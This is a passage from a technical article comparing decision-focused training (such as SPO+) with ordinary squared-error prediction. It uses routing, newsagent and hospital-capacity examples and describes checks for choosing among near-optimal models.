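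On benchmarks in news recommendation and healthcare, models trained this way made better decisions than models trained to minimise squared error. But the proof that regret approaches the lowest possible level assumes that the data include both outcomes for each case. In practice, the paired cases are only roughly alike, especially if doctors chose who joined the programme.

### The case for ordinary training

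When costs add up, as travel times do, the best decision depends only on the average cost of each option given the available information. Those averages are also the predictions with the lowest expected squared error. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing squared error therefore minimizes regret, as Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge.

Ordinary training can even be better when data are limited. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) prove in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that, for costs of this kind, regret can shrink significantly faster as data accumulate with ordinary training than with training directly on decisions. Their result assumes that near-ties between decisions are not too common.

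Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) extend the comparison to nonlinear costs in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. They prove that predicting first gives lower regret than training on decisions if the model class includes the truth and there is enough data. This holds for the whole distribution of regret, so large regrets are also less likely. If the model class does not include the truth, training on decisions gives lower regret.

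A newsagent's order shows both effects. Each unsold copy costs 1 and so does each copy the shop runs short, which makes the median of demand the best order. A shop that predicts first can assume that demand follows a normal distribution, whose median equals its mean, and order the average of past demand. A shop that trains on decisions orders the number that would have cost least in the past, which is the median of past demand. After 100 days of records, the average daily regret is approximately:

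| True demand | Method | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 20 | Predict first, assuming a normal distribution | 0.08 |
| Normal, standard deviation 20 | Train on decisions | 0.13 |
| Exponential, mean 100 | Predict first, assuming a normal distribution | 4.6 |
| Exponential, mean 100 | Train on decisions | 0.5 |
| Exponential, mean 100 | Predict first, assuming an exponential distribution | 0.24 |

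When demand is normal, the average is a more precise estimate than the median, but using the median costs the shop only 0.05 a day. If demand is exponential, and so strongly skewed, wrongly assuming it is normal costs over 4 a day, and more records would hardly reduce this loss. Training on decisions avoids most of it. Checking past demand for skew and fitting a better distribution avoids even more.

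A developer should therefore try to improve the model before changing the loss, although this doesn't always work. Elmachtoub and Grigas report that a linear model trained with SPO+ chose better routes than a random forest, a much more flexible model, even when the true costs were far from linear. But Mandi and colleagues describe a delivery-routing study with fewer than 200 training cases in which decision-focused training had no advantage. Since either method can lead to better decisions, developers should train a model with each and compare the models' decisions on held-out cases.

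### When the decision changes

A model trained for one decision may work poorly for another. Suppose the driver can now also take a 15-minute train. Model M predicts 20 minutes for the faster road, so the driver takes the train and arrives 5 minutes later than necessary. With Model L, the driver still takes the hill road, for a regret of only 2 minutes.

A change in price can have the same effect. SPO+ training stopped at predictions of 10.7 minutes for the valley road and 11.8 for the hill road, because that gap was large enough for the original choice. If the valley road then gets a toll that the driver values at 1.5 minutes, its true cost rises to 11.5, still below the hill road's 12. But its predicted cost rises to 12.2, above the 11.8 predicted for the hill road, so the driver switches to the hill road.

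Lee and colleagues measured this problem by changing the task after training. For routes, they tested the models on trips across the other diagonal of the grid. For the knapsack, they changed the weight limit from 50% of the total weight to 30% or 90%. These are the regrets at degree 8:

| Task | Ordinary training | SPO+ | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, original direction | 15.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
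| Routes, new direction | 14.0% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| Knapsack, original limit of 50% | 2.29% | 0.76% | 0.44% |
| Knapsack, limit of 30% | 4.25% | 1.98% | 1.63% |
| Knapsack, limit of 90% | 2.73% | 3.07% | 1.23% |

SPO+ had less than a third of the regret of ordinary training in the original direction, but about three times as much in the new one. The models had probably learned which roads belonged to good routes in the original direction rather than the cost of each road. Changing the knapsack limit did less damage, and Lee and colleagues' method remained the best at both new limits. A hospital whose number of places varies from year to year may therefore still benefit from decision-focused training, but it should test the model at each capacity it expects.

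In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) limit the problem by restricting how far decision-focused training can move the predictions. They leave the original model unchanged and multiply each prediction by a learned factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where the developer sets the cap ε. With a cap of 5%, Model L's predictions could become 10.9 and 11.55, enough to correct the choice of road. With a cap of 2%, they could reach 11.27 and 11.22, and the driver would still take the hill road. The root-mean-square error can rise by at most ε times the root-mean-square size of the original predictions, so the times remain realistic enough to tell passengers when they will arrive. The method also works with models that have no gradients, such as decision trees.

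### Choosing among near-optimal models

A loss tolerance would exclude Model M, even though it makes the right decision. Developers who include decision-focused models among the candidates therefore need to compare the decisions themselves. Four checks, in order of increasing cost, cover different parts of the path from prediction to outcome:

| Check | Gap it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
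| Precision at the real capacity | Wrong order near the cut-off | Changed conditions, human overrides, a poor label |
| Decision curve | Probabilities too high or too low at the thresholds in use | Limits on places, changed conditions, human overrides, a poor label |
| Stress tests chosen in advance | Failure under foreseeable changes | Unforeseen changes, human overrides, a poor label |
| Randomised trial of the whole process | Any gap that affects the measured outcome during the trial | Small differences, rare harms, later changes |

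**Precision at the real capacity.** The developer tests the models on the same past rounds of applications, which none of them saw in training, using the actual number of places. Suppose there were 20 rounds with 250 places each, and two models agree on 90% of the 5,000 selections. Each model then selects 500 people the other does not, of whom 310 are qualified for one model and 290 for the other. The difference in utility is 0.004, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.002 to 0.010. A difference of much more than one percentage point is therefore unlikely, although the test does not establish which model is better. If one point is too small to matter to the institution, it can choose on other grounds, such as speed or cost.

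This check requires outcomes for everyone either model would select. A bank does not know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a replay would cover only the people its old system accepted. To find out, the bank may have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

**Decision curves.** When users act on a threshold instead of filling a fixed number of places, a decision curve plots net benefit at every threshold t:

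net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / n

At the biopsy threshold of 0.1, for example, each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 people, with risks of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, and gives the net benefit per 1,000:

| Model | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A (true probabilities) | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| B (top groups swapped) | 13.3 | −2.5 |
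| E (everybody between 0.50 and 0.52) | −41.1 | 0 |
| F (everybody at the base rate) | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same curve up to a threshold of 0.5, so doctors who act on risks between 5% and 30% could use either. Above 0.5 the curves separate, and following Model B becomes worse than treating nobody. Developers should agree on the range of plausible thresholds with users before they draw the curves, because otherwise they could pick a range that favours their preferred model. If two curves cross within that range, the choice depends on how many users have each threshold.

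A decision curve can't replace precision at capacity, because a curve that stops at 30% would not show how much worse Model B is at filling ten places.

Before seeing any results, the developer chooses stress tests by listing the changes that could plausibly happen and setting a minimum standard for each. A hospital might test its models on patients from another site, with a blood test missing, and with a third fewer places for patients. Tests at other capacities and prices are especially important for decision-focused models.

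Choosing the tests beforehand prevents a developer from running many and reporting only those that a favourite model passes. It also limits false alarms, though some risk remains. If a model has no real weakness, ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. If every candidate fails the same test, the developer needs different data or a different kind of model.

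Only a randomised trial can show what happens when staff override the model and patients respond to the help they get. The trial should compare complete processes, including the cut-off and the staff who review the predictions, and measure the benefit itself, such as fewer medical crises. If patients compete for the same places, randomising individual patients can give misleading results, because giving one patient a place leaves one fewer for the others. The hospital can randomise whole clinics or rounds of applications instead.

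A trial is rarely practical for choosing between two near-optimal models. Suppose 10% of candidates have a crisis, and the better model would prevent 1.5 more crises per 1,000 candidates. The trial would need over 300,000 candidates per model for that difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, and more if it randomised whole clinics. Trials are more useful for comparing the model that passed the other checks with the hospital's current practice, because that difference may be much larger.
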